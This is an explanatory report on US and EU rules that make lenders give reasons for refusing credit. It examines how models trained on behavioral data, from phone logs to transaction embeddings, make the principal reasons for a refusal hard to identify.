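# Explaining adverse decisions made by models trained on behavioral data

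## Refusals, required reasons and behavioral data

In US law, a bank takes adverse action when it turns down a loan application, cuts a customer's credit limit or will lend only on worse terms. The term also covers insurers' decisions to charge more, landlords' decisions to reject a tenant and employers' decisions to pass over a candidate. A lender that takes adverse action must give the person an adverse action notice, which states the lender's reasons or the person's right to ask for them.

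Congress created the duty to give reasons in 1976, and it still applies. At the time, lenders judged people on a few facts that anyone would expect to matter, such as income, time in the job and existing debts. Many lenders now use machine-learning models, which learn patterns from large amounts of data, and some of those models use records of everyday behavior.

### From a record to a refusal

A credit score is a number that ranks applicants by their estimated risk of not repaying. To calculate scores, a lender uses a scorecard, which is a list of characteristics and the points each one is worth. The lender builds it by looking at past customers whose accounts turned out well or badly and assigning points to the characteristics that were more common among the good accounts. A new applicant's score is the sum of the points for the characteristics found in their application form and credit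 report.

The US Senate's banking committee described such systems in a report of January 1976, which survives in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), the White House file on the bill. Scoring systems of the time typically used eight to twelve characteristics. The committee also printed figures from one large retailer for the spring of 1974, which link the score to what customers went on to do. A selection of the retailer's score bands:

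| Score | Share of balances two to eight months overdue |
|---|---|
| 180–189 | 10.23% |
| 210–219 | 6.83% |
| 220–229 | 5.76% |
| 240–249 | 4.22% |
| 270–279 | 3.25% |
| 300–309 | 2.61% |
| 330 and up | 2.02% |

An applicant who scores 214 therefore belongs to a group in which just under 7 percent of the money owed was seriously late. This is an estimate for the group, so the retailer cannot know from the score alone whether this applicant would have fallen behind.

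The refusal comes from a separate step, in which the lender picks a cutoff and turns down everyone who scores below it. Suppose the retailer had set its cutoff at 220. It would refuse an applicant with 214 points and accept one with 221, although the share of balances that are late differs by only about one percentage point between their score bands. A cutoff of 210 would have let both in. The retailer chooses the cutoff by deciding how much loss to accept in exchange for more sales. Even in the lowest band, about nine dollars in ten were not in the late category, so a cutoff anywhere on this scale would very likely turn away many people who would have paid. The figures also cover only customers the retailer had accepted, since refused applicants never get an account that could prove the estimate wrong.

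Some senators on the committee disliked scoring altogether because it judges each applicant by the record of other people who happen to be similar. The majority thought that a carefully built system was still fairer than a loan officer's impressions. More important here, a scorecard with about ten entries lets a lender compare a refused applicant's points with those of someone who passed and see at once which entries account for the six-point shortfall.

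### The right to reasons

Before 1976, the Fair Credit Reporting Act already required a creditor that refused an applicant because of a credit report to disclose that fact and name the credit bureau. The creditor did not have to disclose what in the report had counted against the applicant. In comments attached to the House committee's report, Representative Leonor Sullivan wrote that people went to the bureau, read their files and found nothing that looked adverse. She proposed a right to reasons in the committee, but the proposal failed on an 18 to 18 tie. The right became law through the Senate's version of the bill.

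The U.S. Congress passed the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, which President Gerald Ford signed on March 23, 1976. The duty to give reasons took effect twelve months later. A 1974 act had banned credit discrimination by sex or marital status, and the amendments added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights. They defined adverse action as the denial or withdrawal of credit, a change in the terms of an existing arrangement, or a refusal to lend substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested. The definition excludes a refusal to extend more credit on an account already in default or beyond an agreed limit. A notice of adverse action must contain the specific reasons for it, but the regulation under the Act requires only the principal reasons, meaning the main factors behind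 the decision.

Congress deliberately put this duty in a discrimination statute. The Senate committee argued that a lender who may have to explain a refusal is much less likely to base it on improper grounds. A lawyer at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare told the White House that creditors who must explain their standards would have an incentive to choose relevant ones. Both were predictions made without measurements, and both depend on honest notices. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a creditor that could state an innocuous reason in place of the real one could refuse someone because of a protected trait (a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law forbids as a basis for decisions) and never have to admit it.

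The committee also wanted notices to educate applicants. An applicant who learns that the lender refused credit because of a short time at the present address, a recent job change or too much existing debt knows what might improve the application. The committee expected this knowledge to spread among borrowers over time and to increase competition between lenders.

The committee also wanted notices to expose mistakes, because a creditor may have worked from wrong or incomplete information that only the applicant can notice. Creditors who already volunteered their reasons had found that applicants often corrected or added to what was on the form, after which the creditor changed its decision and made a profitable loan. The department's lawyer thought that knowing the reason for a refusal would also help people know what to look for in the credit bureau's file.

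Creditors objected to the cost of giving written reasons for every adverse decision, while consumer representatives thought the cost estimates were inflated. Congress compromised by letting lenders wait to give reasons until the applicant asked for them. The committee said it did not expect long personal letters and that a short checklist would be enough. Its report reprints examples that witnesses supplied. One lists length of employment, lack of credit references, references that are too new, time in residence, income too low for the limit requested, and too many other obligations. In another, the lender refuses an applicant for insufficient length of residence and invites a new application later. In a third, the lender gives insufficient income as the reason and asks whether the applicant has other income not listed on the form.

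Each of those reasons is a fact the applicant already knows and can check, and its bearing on repayment is obvious. A checklist therefore looked sufficient in 1976. The committee did not have to consider what a lender should write when the deciding factor is one no applicant would think of, or when there is no deciding factor.

### Behavioral data

Behavioral data are records of what people do, other than their record of repaying debts. In credit they include purchases, the type of phone or computer used to apply, browsing and the movement of money through a bank account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a policy statement the bureau withdrew in 2025, gives the example of a lender that lowers a customer's credit limit because of the kind of place where they shop or the kind of goods they buy. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission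 had already accused the card company CompuCredit of a similar practice, reducing credit lines partly because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

Similar records exist outside credit. A car insurer can set a premium by how hard and how late at night a customer drives, measured by a phone or a device in the car. A landlord can have a screening company review an applicant's bank transactions. An employer can score how a candidate plays an online game or how long they take on each test question. The duty to explain is narrower in these fields. As the CFPB noted in its circular, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act binds only creditors, and insurers, landlords and employers owe a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act only when they have relied on a consumer report, such as a file from a credit bureau. The source of a record can therefore matter as much as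 its content, even in lending. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), a borrower refused over rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained that history.

An applicant who is told that a loan was refused because of a missed payment in March knows whether that happened, can dispute it if it did not, sees why a lender would care, and can work out that paying on time will help. Another applicant might be told that the cause was their choice of email provider. This may be true, and such signals can help predict default, but there is no error to correct, and the connection with repayment is obscure. US rules do not require the lender to explain that connection. Switching providers would be easy and would presumably not change the odds of repayment. Such a notice might still help expose the lender's methods to a regulator,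 but the applicant can learn almost nothing useful from it.

The less a behavior has to do with the ability to pay, the harder it is to explain a refusal based on it. An email address is remote from repayment, but paying rent on time every month is very much like repaying a loan, even if no debt appears on a credit report. Federal regulators drew a similar distinction in a joint statement that the CFPB cited. They wrote that cash-flow data, which relate directly to how people manage their money, may carry less risk for consumers than other unconventional data.

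### Two meanings of "proxy"

A proxy is a variable that stands in for another, and in lending the word has two uses that are easy to confuse.

A proxy for creditworthiness stands in for the ability and willingness to repay, which no lender can observe directly. Nearly every entry on a scorecard is a proxy in this sense, including widely accepted ones. Years at the same address, for example, earn points because people who move less often have tended to repay.

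A proxy for a protected trait is a variable closely correlated with a characteristic such as race or sex. A lender that never asks about race can still treat applicants differently by race, intentionally or unknowingly, if it scores a proxy such as neighborhood.

Age is a protected trait, but it can also be a strong proxy for creditworthiness. The House committee's report, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library file, includes figures from the retailer Montgomery Ward on customers of different ages. Among those aged 18 to 24, 7.95 percent of balances were two to eight months overdue, compared with 1.63 percent among those aged 65 and over. Congress allowed scoring systems to use age only if they were statistically sound and did not mark elderly applicants down. If young people showed some behavioral signal more often than old people, that signal would predict late payment at such a retailer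 quite well, even if it had no other connection with repayment. The lender could accurately describe it as a predictor of risk, and a rejected applicant who read its name in a notice would have no way to tell that it worked only by tracking age.

Regulators still worry about this overlap, though they disagree about what the law forbids. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records, which look like sensible evidence of reliability, can serve as proxies for unfair lending, as PYMNTS reported. The CFPB had already removed liability for disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in a rule published in April 2026 and described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Disparate impact is the unequal effect of a neutral rule, whatever the lender's intent. The change took effect on July 21. The National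 Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* quotes the new official interpretation, under which a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it to favor or disfavor people on that basis.

### A duty designed for a dozen factors

Shanklin and colleagues note that the 2026 rule left the duty to give reasons in place, and at least one state is adding to it. Crosman (2026) reported in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from January 1, 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions about customers, show a refused customer all the data that the AI used, and offer a way to correct inaccuracies. Full disclosure should help people find errors, but it does not give them a reason for the refusal, because a customer who receives a thousand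 correct entries still does not know which of them led to it.

A lender may have no good way to identify the principal reasons for a refusal when many inputs each contribute a little. On a scorecard with ten entries, two or three will often account for most of an applicant's shortfall, and the lender can name them. Federal credit-reporting law generally limits the key factors that a person receives with a credit score to four. If a model has 500 inputs that each lower the applicant's score by the same tiny amount, any four account for less than one percent of the shortfall, and there is no basis for calling one set of four the principal reasons over another. Inputs that behave like this are diffuse signals. No real model is quite so even, and how closely a given model resembles this one has to be measured.

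A lender with such a model could hand over the full list of inputs, which would be accurate but hardly usable by anyone. It could name four inputs and leave nearly all of the decision unexplained. Or it could group the inputs under a broad heading such as "purchasing history", which would no longer tell the applicant what counted. The 1976 committee expected a short checklist to deter discrimination, teach borrowers and expose mistakes, which was reasonable with a dozen familiar factors. When hundreds or thousands of weak signals produce the refusal, whether any notice can do the same depends first on what those signals are and how a model combines them.

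## How behavior becomes a score

A lender that scores behavior still follows the steps of a 1970s scorecard, from collecting records to applying a cutoff. But phones, websites and bank accounts now produce records without anyone filling in a form, and in the newest systems the software derives its own inputs from the raw data.

### Ten signals at a furniture shop

The founding study of this kind of scoring, *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018), analyzed 270,399 purchases at a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop delivered first and invoiced later, so each order was in effect a small loan.

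The retailer's website collected ten facts about each buyer, which the researchers call the digital footprint. They are the device type, the operating system, how the buyer reached the site, whether the browser blocked tracking, the time of day, the email provider, whether the email address contained the buyer's name, whether it contained a number, whether the buyer typed their name or address in lower case, and whether they mistyped their email address. Turning these facts into model inputs took almost no work. For example, an order at 1:14 a.m. from an email address ending in digits becomes "night" and "number in email".

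To train a model, the researchers also needed to know who paid. A buyer had 14 days, followed by three reminders. If the money still had not arrived, the shop passed the claim to a debt collector, on average three and a half months after the order, and the researchers counted that as a default. The shop had a credit bureau score for 254,808 of the purchases, and 0.9 percent of those ended in default. The rate varied a good deal with the footprint:

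| Signal | Lower-risk value | Default rate | Higher-risk value | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | iOS (Apple) | 1.07% | Android | 1.79% |
| Device | Desktop | 0.74% | Mobile phone | 2.14% |
| Email provider | T-Online | 0.51% | Yahoo | 1.96% |
| Time of order | Evening | 0.85% | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 1.97% |
| Name and address | With capitals | 0.84% | In lower case | 2.14% |
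| Email address | Typed correctly | 0.88% | Mistyped at first | 5.09% |

The researchers combined the signals using logistic regression, a standard way to build a scorecard. The model starts from a base value and adds a weight for each signal that the buyer shows. Training finds the weights that best fit the past defaults. The total, L, is the estimated log odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. The estimated probability of default is then 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

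With the study's weights, a buyer who clicks on an advertisement in the evening, on a Windows desktop, and uses a Gmx email address with neither their name nor a number in it has log odds of −4.92, a risk of 0.7 percent. Using an Android phone instead of the desktop adds 1.05 to the log odds, a Yahoo address adds 0.75 and ordering after midnight adds 0.80, which brings the total to −2.32 and the risk to 8.9 percent. Typing in lower case adds another 0.76, raising the risk to 17.4 percent.

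The shop refused invoice purchases to anyone whose predicted default rate was above 10 percent. Its prediction also used the bureau score, so the calculation above does not reproduce its decisions, but it shows how a missing capital letter could change a decision. A lender using this model could easily find true reasons for a refusal, since four weights account for the entire difference in predicted risk between this buyer and the desktop buyer.

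### How well the footprint predicts

Berg and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of defaulters a lender would catch against the share of paying customers it would turn away, for every possible cutoff. The area under it is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen paying customer. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent, and a perfect ranking gives 100 percent.

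The bureau score alone reached an AUC of 68.3 percent, the footprint alone 69.6 percent, and the two together 73.6 percent. The figures barely fell, to 68.0, 68.8 and 72.8 percent, when the researchers fitted the model on half of the purchases and tested it on the other half. Combining the scores helps because their correlation is only about 10 percent, so they contain largely different information. The footprint also worked for 15,591 purchases by customers without a bureau score, reaching 68.3 percent in the same kind of test.

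A model with an AUC of this size is valuable to a lender with many customers, but its scores are weak evidence about whether any one of them will pay. For example, more than 98 in 100 Android users paid.

The gap in default rates between iOS and Android users is as large as the gap between buyers with a median bureau score and those at the 80th percentile. Income is the most likely explanation, since Berg and colleagues cite research in which owning an iOS device was among the best predictors of a high income. They suggest that other signals reflect character, such as a tendency toward impulse buying or concern for reputation. They did not try to establish which explanation applies to each signal, and most signals probably have several. Even the lender may therefore not know why an applicant's phone counted against them.

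An unpaid furniture invoice is also very different from an unpaid mortgage. There is some evidence that the footprint is informative beyond the shop, because it predicted later changes in returning customers' bureau scores. When the footprint looked worse than the bureau score, the bureau score tended to fall. However, the buyers in the study had no particular reason to change their habits to get a better score.

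### Thousands of indicators from a phone

A list of ten signals fits on one page, but Björkegren and Grissen (2017) used about 5,500 in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*. They worked with a telecom company in South America that was moving customers from prepaid plans to monthly bills, which gave each customer about 30 dollars of credit a month. The company wanted to learn who was risky, so it accepted people with good, bad and missing credit histories, provided they used their phones enough. Few lenders have repayment data on people they would normally refuse. Of the 7,068 customers in the data, 11 percent defaulted, defined as paying more than 15 days late.

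The raw data were logs of calls and text messages, with times, durations and cell towers but no content. The researchers listed every event, counted the events by characteristic (calls by hour of the day, for example, or minutes spoken with each contact), and then calculated the average, spread, trend and rhythm of each set of counts. They favored indicators with an intuitive link to repayment. For instance, phone use that repeats every month may mean the customer has a salary. They did not use the identities of a customer's contacts because they were reluctant to suggest that the people someone knows should affect their chance of a loan.

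No single indicator predicted default well. The strongest, a measure of how regularly phone use repeated, had an absolute correlation of 0.16 with default, which accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation. Models that combined the indicators reached AUCs between 0.61 and 0.76 among customers with a credit file, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for models based on credit bureau data. The bureau models were easy to outperform here because many of the files contained very little information.

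The most accurate models were the least stable. One had an AUC of 0.76 when the researchers trained and tested it on the same period, but only 0.60 on later customers. Models that compared customers only with others who had switched plans in the same week scored lower at first, 0.62 and 0.63, but stayed close to that on later customers. Some of the first model's apparent accuracy had evidently come from events in particular weeks. A reason drawn from such a model could accurately explain how it reached the score and still describe a coincidence of timing that has no bearing on whether the customer will pay.

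The telecom company later adopted a scoring system that used similar data and methods. By the time of the study, phone-based lending was already common elsewhere. For example, 27 percent of Kenyans had taken out a digital loan.

### Inputs that people still choose

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient boosting as the usual choice today for an accurate scorecard, often with a separate tool to explain its output afterwards. Logistic models remain the reference point for regulators and industry. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of questions about the applicant, and is trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. An input may appear in many trees, combined with different inputs in each, so it has no fixed weight. For example, a late-night order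 might count heavily against a new customer and hardly at all against a long-standing one. The inputs still have names, because people designed them.

The same is true of most cash-flow underwriting, in which a lender scores the movement of money through the applicant's bank account. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) describes how this works at Slope, which lends to small businesses. Recurring payments are central because they are evidence of future income and obligations. An expected payment that doesn't arrive is also informative. Inputs based on recurring payments account for more than half of the influence in Slope's model of default.

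CADENCE is a small neural network that Wu and Huang built to improve those inputs. It takes the past payments between a business and one customer or supplier and estimates the probability that the next payment will come after each number of days from 1 to 200, or not at all. In a test on real loan applications, its estimates would have let Slope raise its approval rate by 18.2 percent without higher losses, or cut its loss rate by 13.1 percent without approving fewer applicants.

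These gains come from a complex model, but its output has a plain meaning. A business owner can understand and dispute the claim "Your largest regular customer has probably stopped paying you." But a mistake can enter earlier, when Slope uses a language model to label each transaction. About a third of the money coming into the businesses in its data arrives as generic transfers. If the software labels a client's monthly fee as a loan, the owner can correct the label only after finding out that it mattered.

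### Inputs that a model makes for itself

Several large financial companies no longer design every input by hand. They use transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and first train them on millions of customer histories without labels showing who defaulted. The model learns to predict the next part of a history, or a part that its developers have hidden. The developers then adapt it to a task such as predicting default. The result is often called a foundation model because one round of initial training can serve many tasks.

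*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, the system at the digital bank Nubank. Suppose a customer spends 84 reais at a pharmacy on Tuesday, March 10. The software converts the payment into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. One token stands for money going out, one for which of 21 ranges the amount falls in, one each for March, the 10th and Tuesday, and several for fragments of the written description. A transaction takes 14 tokens on average, so the model's limit of 2,048 tokens covers roughly the last 150 transactions.

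In the larger version of the model, each token then becomes a list of 1,024 numbers. The list passes through 24 layers of calculation, and each layer changes it according to the tokens that came before it. The pharmacy payment can therefore end up with different numbers after a run of hospital bills than after a run of cosmetics purchases. The list at the final token summarizes the whole history and is called an embedding.

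An embedding gives a lender nothing to cite in a notice, because its numbers have no assigned meanings such as "pharmacy spending" or "late salary". Training sets them to whatever helps the predictions. The lender could correctly calculate that the 400th number raised an applicant's estimated risk, but the applicant couldn't do anything with that information. The lender could instead trace the score back to the tokens, which do have meanings. But there may be two thousand of them, and a token like "Tuesday" matters only in combination with the others.

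Nubank combines the embedding with 291 conventional inputs, including credit bureau scores. The combined model replaced a gradient-boosting model and had a 1.25 percent higher AUC. If the old AUC had been 75 percent, the new one would be about 75.9 percent. Braithwaite and colleagues say this is three times the improvement that usually makes a material difference to the business.

They also tested the embedding and the conventional inputs separately on a smaller dataset. The AUC was 0.96 percent lower without the embedding than with both, and 2.83 percent lower without the conventional inputs. Nubank could thus use only inputs with names and lose roughly one percent of its AUC. But it has reason to use fewer of them, because the embedding made some of the hand-designed transaction inputs redundant, and the researchers could remove 90 percent of those without any loss.

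Revolut, another digital bank, uses a wider range of behavior. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 24 billion events from 26 million users. The events include card payments, trades, messages from the bank and movements within its app. The researchers split each event into fields and paired each field with its value and time. The model's vocabulary has about 60 field names and 28,000 tokens for values. The researchers hid individual values, whole events or every instance of a field, and trained the model to fill them in.

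They then adapted PRAGMA to predict whether a borrower would default within the first 12 months. The largest version's AUC was 12.4 percent higher than that of Revolut's specialized model. The area under the precision-recall curve, a related measure that puts more emphasis on finding the few people who default, was 130.2 percent higher. Revolut treats the absolute figures as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell whether PRAGMA is very good or the earlier model was poor. If the gain holds up in practice, Revolut would lose far more accuracy than Nubank would by giving up such a model to get clearer reasons.

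### Who decides credit this way

Nubank is the clearest case. It runs nuFormer every day on all of its more than 100 million customers in one market and uses the results in credit decisions, such as whether to raise a customer's limit. It also uses versions of nuFormer for other loans and in a second market.

In the United States, the lender Affirm has begun using a transformer-based model when shoppers ask to pay in installments at checkout, according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026). The model approves some people whom Affirm's earlier models would have declined, including people without a FICO score, the most widely used US credit score. Transformers can also use conventional inputs, so Affirm's use of one does not establish that it relies on inputs without names.

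Revolut's use of PRAGMA in lending is less certain. The model's results come from tests on past data. Alves (2026), in *Revolut desafia banca tradicional com nova unidade dedicada de Inteligência Artificial*, says the model feeds real-time risk assessment, and Jenkins-Smalley (2026), in *Revolut Launches Dedicated AI Research Division*, mentions better accuracy on credit risk. Both suggest that Revolut uses the model in practice, but "risk" may refer to fraud, and neither is evidence that PRAGMA decides loan applications.

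Visa has published research on a similar model but did not apply it to lending. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on about six billion card transactions. The model improved detection of abnormal card activity by 111 percent over Visa's existing system, on an internal measure, and merchant recommendations by 104 percent. Visa was still working toward full deployment. Slope was still using an older method to detect recurring payments when Wu and Huang tested CADENCE.

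Lenders' use of behavioral data is therefore well established, but their use of embeddings to decide credit has been confirmed in only a few places. Most applicants refused today were probably scored by a model with named inputs.

### Four sources of difficulty

Names alone do not make a decision easy to explain. A model may present any combination of four obstacles to finding the principal reasons for a score.

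Behavioral scores can be hard to explain partly because they combine many weak inputs. In Björkegren and Grissen's data, thousands of indicators were each slightly related to default, and the accuracy came from adding them up. No short list of reasons can account for a decision made this way. The furniture shop's model did not have this problem, because its largest weights were big enough to matter individually.

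Sparse inputs are absent for nearly everyone, which makes their weights hard to estimate. Only 3,500 of the furniture shop's scored customers mistyped their email address, and about 180 of them defaulted, which was enough to establish a large effect. A signal that appeared once in 10,000 purchases would have turned up about 25 times in the same data, probably with no defaults. A model might still give it a weight, and a notice that cited it would be very specific but quite possibly based on chance. Visa's network has more than 150 million merchants, and any given cardholder never visits most of them. Yeh and colleagues pool rare merchants under shared labels, which helps the model learn but removes the shop's name from the input.

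When inputs are correlated, it is unclear which one is responsible for a decision. At the furniture shop, device type and operating system had an association of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the overlap were complete, all phone users and nobody else would use Android. A model could then add 1.0 to the log odds for Android and nothing for the phone, or the reverse, or 0.5 for each, and every applicant would get the same score. But one notice would list the operating system and another the device. With an even split, both might be left off a short list because a third factor ranked higher. Berg and colleagues avoided the problem by merging the two variables into combinations such as "mobile phone with Android", which is easy with ten variables but much harder with 5,500.

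Finally, an input that a model learned during training may have no name. Even if one number in an embedding accounted for an entire refusal, the lender would know which input was responsible but could not describe it.

### The example lender

The effect of many weak inputs is easiest to see in a model without the other three obstacles. The example lender is an invented company that scores applicants on forty yes-or-no signals, such as whether they applied after midnight. Each signal has a name and a weight that the lender knows exactly. The signals are independent, so an applicant who shows one is no more or less likely to show any other.

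The score is the log odds of default. It starts at −3.0, and each signal present adds 0.1, so an applicant with k signals has a score of −3.0 + 0.1k. The lender accepts applicants with at most 14 signals.

| Signals present | Log odds | Estimated risk of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 4.7% | Accept |
| 10 | −2.0 | 11.9% | Accept |
| 14 | −1.6 | 16.8% | Accept |
| 15 | −1.5 | 18.2% | Refuse |
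| 18 | −1.2 | 23.1% | Refuse |
| 40 | 1.0 | 73.1% | Refuse |

These signals are weak by design. Ten of them together add less to the log odds here than ordering from an Android phone instead of a desktop did at the furniture shop.

The refused applicant has 18 signals, which give an estimated risk of 23.1 percent. Removing any one signal would lower the risk to 21.4 percent, and the lender would still refuse. The applicant's log odds are 0.4 above the highest the lender accepts. That difference equals the combined weight of four signals, and because all 18 have the same weight, any four would account for it.

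## What the law requires an explanation to say

In the United States, the example lender's letter to the applicant it refused must follow Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the CFPB's official commentary on it. Both focus on which factors counted in the decision, while European law focuses more on how a system turned a person's data into a result.

### The standard in Regulation B

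Regulation B requires a creditor to give specific, principal reasons. According to the text reproduced on the compliance website BankersOnline, the creditor may not just cite its internal standards or policies, or just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. A lender that uses a score must therefore look at the inputs to that score.

The CFPB's commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, contains most of the detail. The reasons a creditor gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. When a scoring system produced the refusal, the creditor may cite only factors in that system and must include every factor that was a principal reason.

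Many lenders combine a score with an employee's judgment, and the reasons must then come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score alone leads to the denial, the lender must cite scored factors. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then denies the application, the lender must cite what the employee reviewed. Some lenders send borderline scores to an employee, and a denial at that point requires reasons from both stages. If a single fact, such as a past bankruptcy, triggers automatic denial, the lender must disclose that fact.

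The CFPB requires much less of creditors in making reasons understandable than in making them accurate. A creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It must also disclose the real reason even when the link to repayment is obscure, as in the commentary's example of "age of automobile".

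A lender that used the furniture shop's model could therefore give "operating system of your device" as a reason without further explanation. An Android user might guess that having an Android phone counted against them. If the reason were "regularity of phone use", one of the stronger signals in the South American phone data, few applicants would know whether their use had been too regular or not regular enough. Either notice could be true and specific and still leave the applicant unable to act on it.

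The CFPB sets no maximum number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. This advice rarely conflicts with the ban on leaving out a principal reason when a lender uses an old scorecard, but it does for the example lender. The refused applicant's 18 signals all have the same weight, so either all of them are principal reasons or none are. If all of them are, the notice must list all 18. If none are, the lender must still send a notice but has no principal reasons to list in it.

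The lender could instead write that the applicant showed 18 signals and that it accepts at most 14. This describes the decision exactly, but it is little more than a statement that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score, one of the two answers that Regulation B forbids.

The commentary does not require lenders to use any one method for selecting reasons. It describes two acceptable methods, which both compare the applicant's points on every factor with an average, and it permits others that give substantially similar results. A lender could apply such a method correctly and still give four reasons that explain very little of the decision.

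### Notices based on consumer reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes separate duties on anyone who takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report. They must tell the consumer which agency supplied the report, that the agency did not make the decision, and that the consumer can get a free copy and dispute errors. If they used a credit score, they must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it.

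As the CFPB noted in Circular 2023-03, the Act defines key factors as all the relevant elements that hurt the person's score, listed in order of importance. The list is limited to four factors, or five if the number of recent inquiries about the person is one of them.

Key factors explain a credit score, which may have little to do with the refusal. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with an excellent bureau score because their bank account shows irregular income. The key factors might be a high balance on one card and a fairly short credit history, which kept the score from being even higher. The applicant could pay off the card and be refused again for the same reason. The CFPB therefore does not accept a list of key factors as a statement of reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender also has to do more than disclose that it used a credit report. If overdue debts in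 the report led to the refusal, the lender has to give them as a reason.

Outside credit, there may be no second notice giving reasons. A landlord who rejects a tenant because of a screening report that contains no credit score must name the screening company, but the Act does not require the landlord to give reasons. The tenant can obtain the report and look for something adverse in it, as borrowers had to do before 1976.

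### Two circulars and an objection

The CFPB tried to settle how the 1976 duty applies to machine learning in two circulars to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. The first, from May 2022, addressed whether creditors must still give specific reasons when their algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying any, a question quoted in the National Consumer Law Center's library entry *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The bureau said they must, so a lender that could not work out its model's reasons could not lawfully use that model to refuse people. In a footnote, the bureau warned that explanations produced afterwards by a separate tool only approximate the model, and that a creditor must be able to check their accuracy.

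Circular 2023-03, issued in September 2023, dealt with lenders that can identify a reason but describe it badly. The CFPB publishes sample notices with a checklist of common reasons, and lenders had an incentive to tick the closest box. The CFPB pointed out that an appendix to Regulation B already forbids this. If the true reason is not on the list, the lender must write it in.

The bureau then gave two examples. In the first, a lender rejects an applicant because its model counted their profession against them, and gives the reason as "insufficient projected income". That would probably break the rules, even if the lender believes the profession matters because of what it pays. In the second, a lender cuts a customer's credit line because of where they shop or what they buy. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender would likely have to disclose details such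 as the type of establishment, its location or the type of goods.

The commentary does not require a creditor to explain why a factor matters. The bureau reasoned that naming the factor precisely may therefore be even more important when its connection with repayment is not intuitive.

Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), two lawyers at the firm Covington & Burling, objected within a month in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*. They accepted the rule on checklists as well established but argued that the bureau had invented a heightened standard for complex models. In their view, describing which purchases led to a reduced credit line would in effect force a creditor to explain how or why purchasing history counted, which the commentary does not require. They also cited "age of automobile" as evidence that the commentary already covers surprising factors without requiring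 extra detail, and noted that the bureau had promised in its 2022 circular to apply the same standard to sophisticated and conventional methods.

The last point is fair. Nothing in the commentary supports the 2023 circular's statement that specificity is "particularly important" for complex algorithms, and a vague reason is just as vague in a decision made with a paper scorecard. The argument about "how or why" is weaker. If a model deducts points for purchases at pawn shops, those purchases are the factor that the creditor scored, and naming them tells the customer what counted. Explaining why they counted would be a further step, such as stating that customers who use pawn shops default more often. "Purchasing history" is a heading for hundreds of possible factors, and Regulation B's appendix had long ruled out that kind of heading. A creditor that considers only references from banks must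 write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" is too broad.

The objection would be stronger against a lender whose model uses a single input built from all of a customer's purchases. "Purchasing history" might then be the most accurate name available, and the lender might not know which purchases mattered. The circular advises disclosing the type of establishment, which is possible only if someone can identify it.

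### What still binds lenders

Mogilnicki and Stein also warned that the next leadership can easily rescind guidance written without public input. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center counted 67 guidance documents that the bureau withdrew that day, including these two.

The legal requirements remain in place after the CFPB's withdrawal of its circulars. The circulars only interpreted those requirements and imposed none of their own, as the second one acknowledged. A creditor must still give specific reasons drawn from factors it actually scored, and it must include every principal reason. It still may not choose the closest reason on a checklist when none of those listed is accurate. The regulation has no exception for creditors whose models are too complicated to explain, so a lender that wanted one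 would have to persuade a court to create it.

Lenders no longer have the regulator's opinion on behavioral data. A lender that gives "purchasing history" as a reason can now argue that no official text condemns the phrase, but none approves it, and an applicant or a state regulator could still argue that it is not specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects creditors who follow an official interpretation in good faith, but the interpretation they would have to follow is the commentary, which requires the actual reasons.

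### Europe and the logic of a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly all processing of personal data, not only credit decisions. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them and to information about its source. If an automated decision falls under Article 22, the company must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for the person.

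Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

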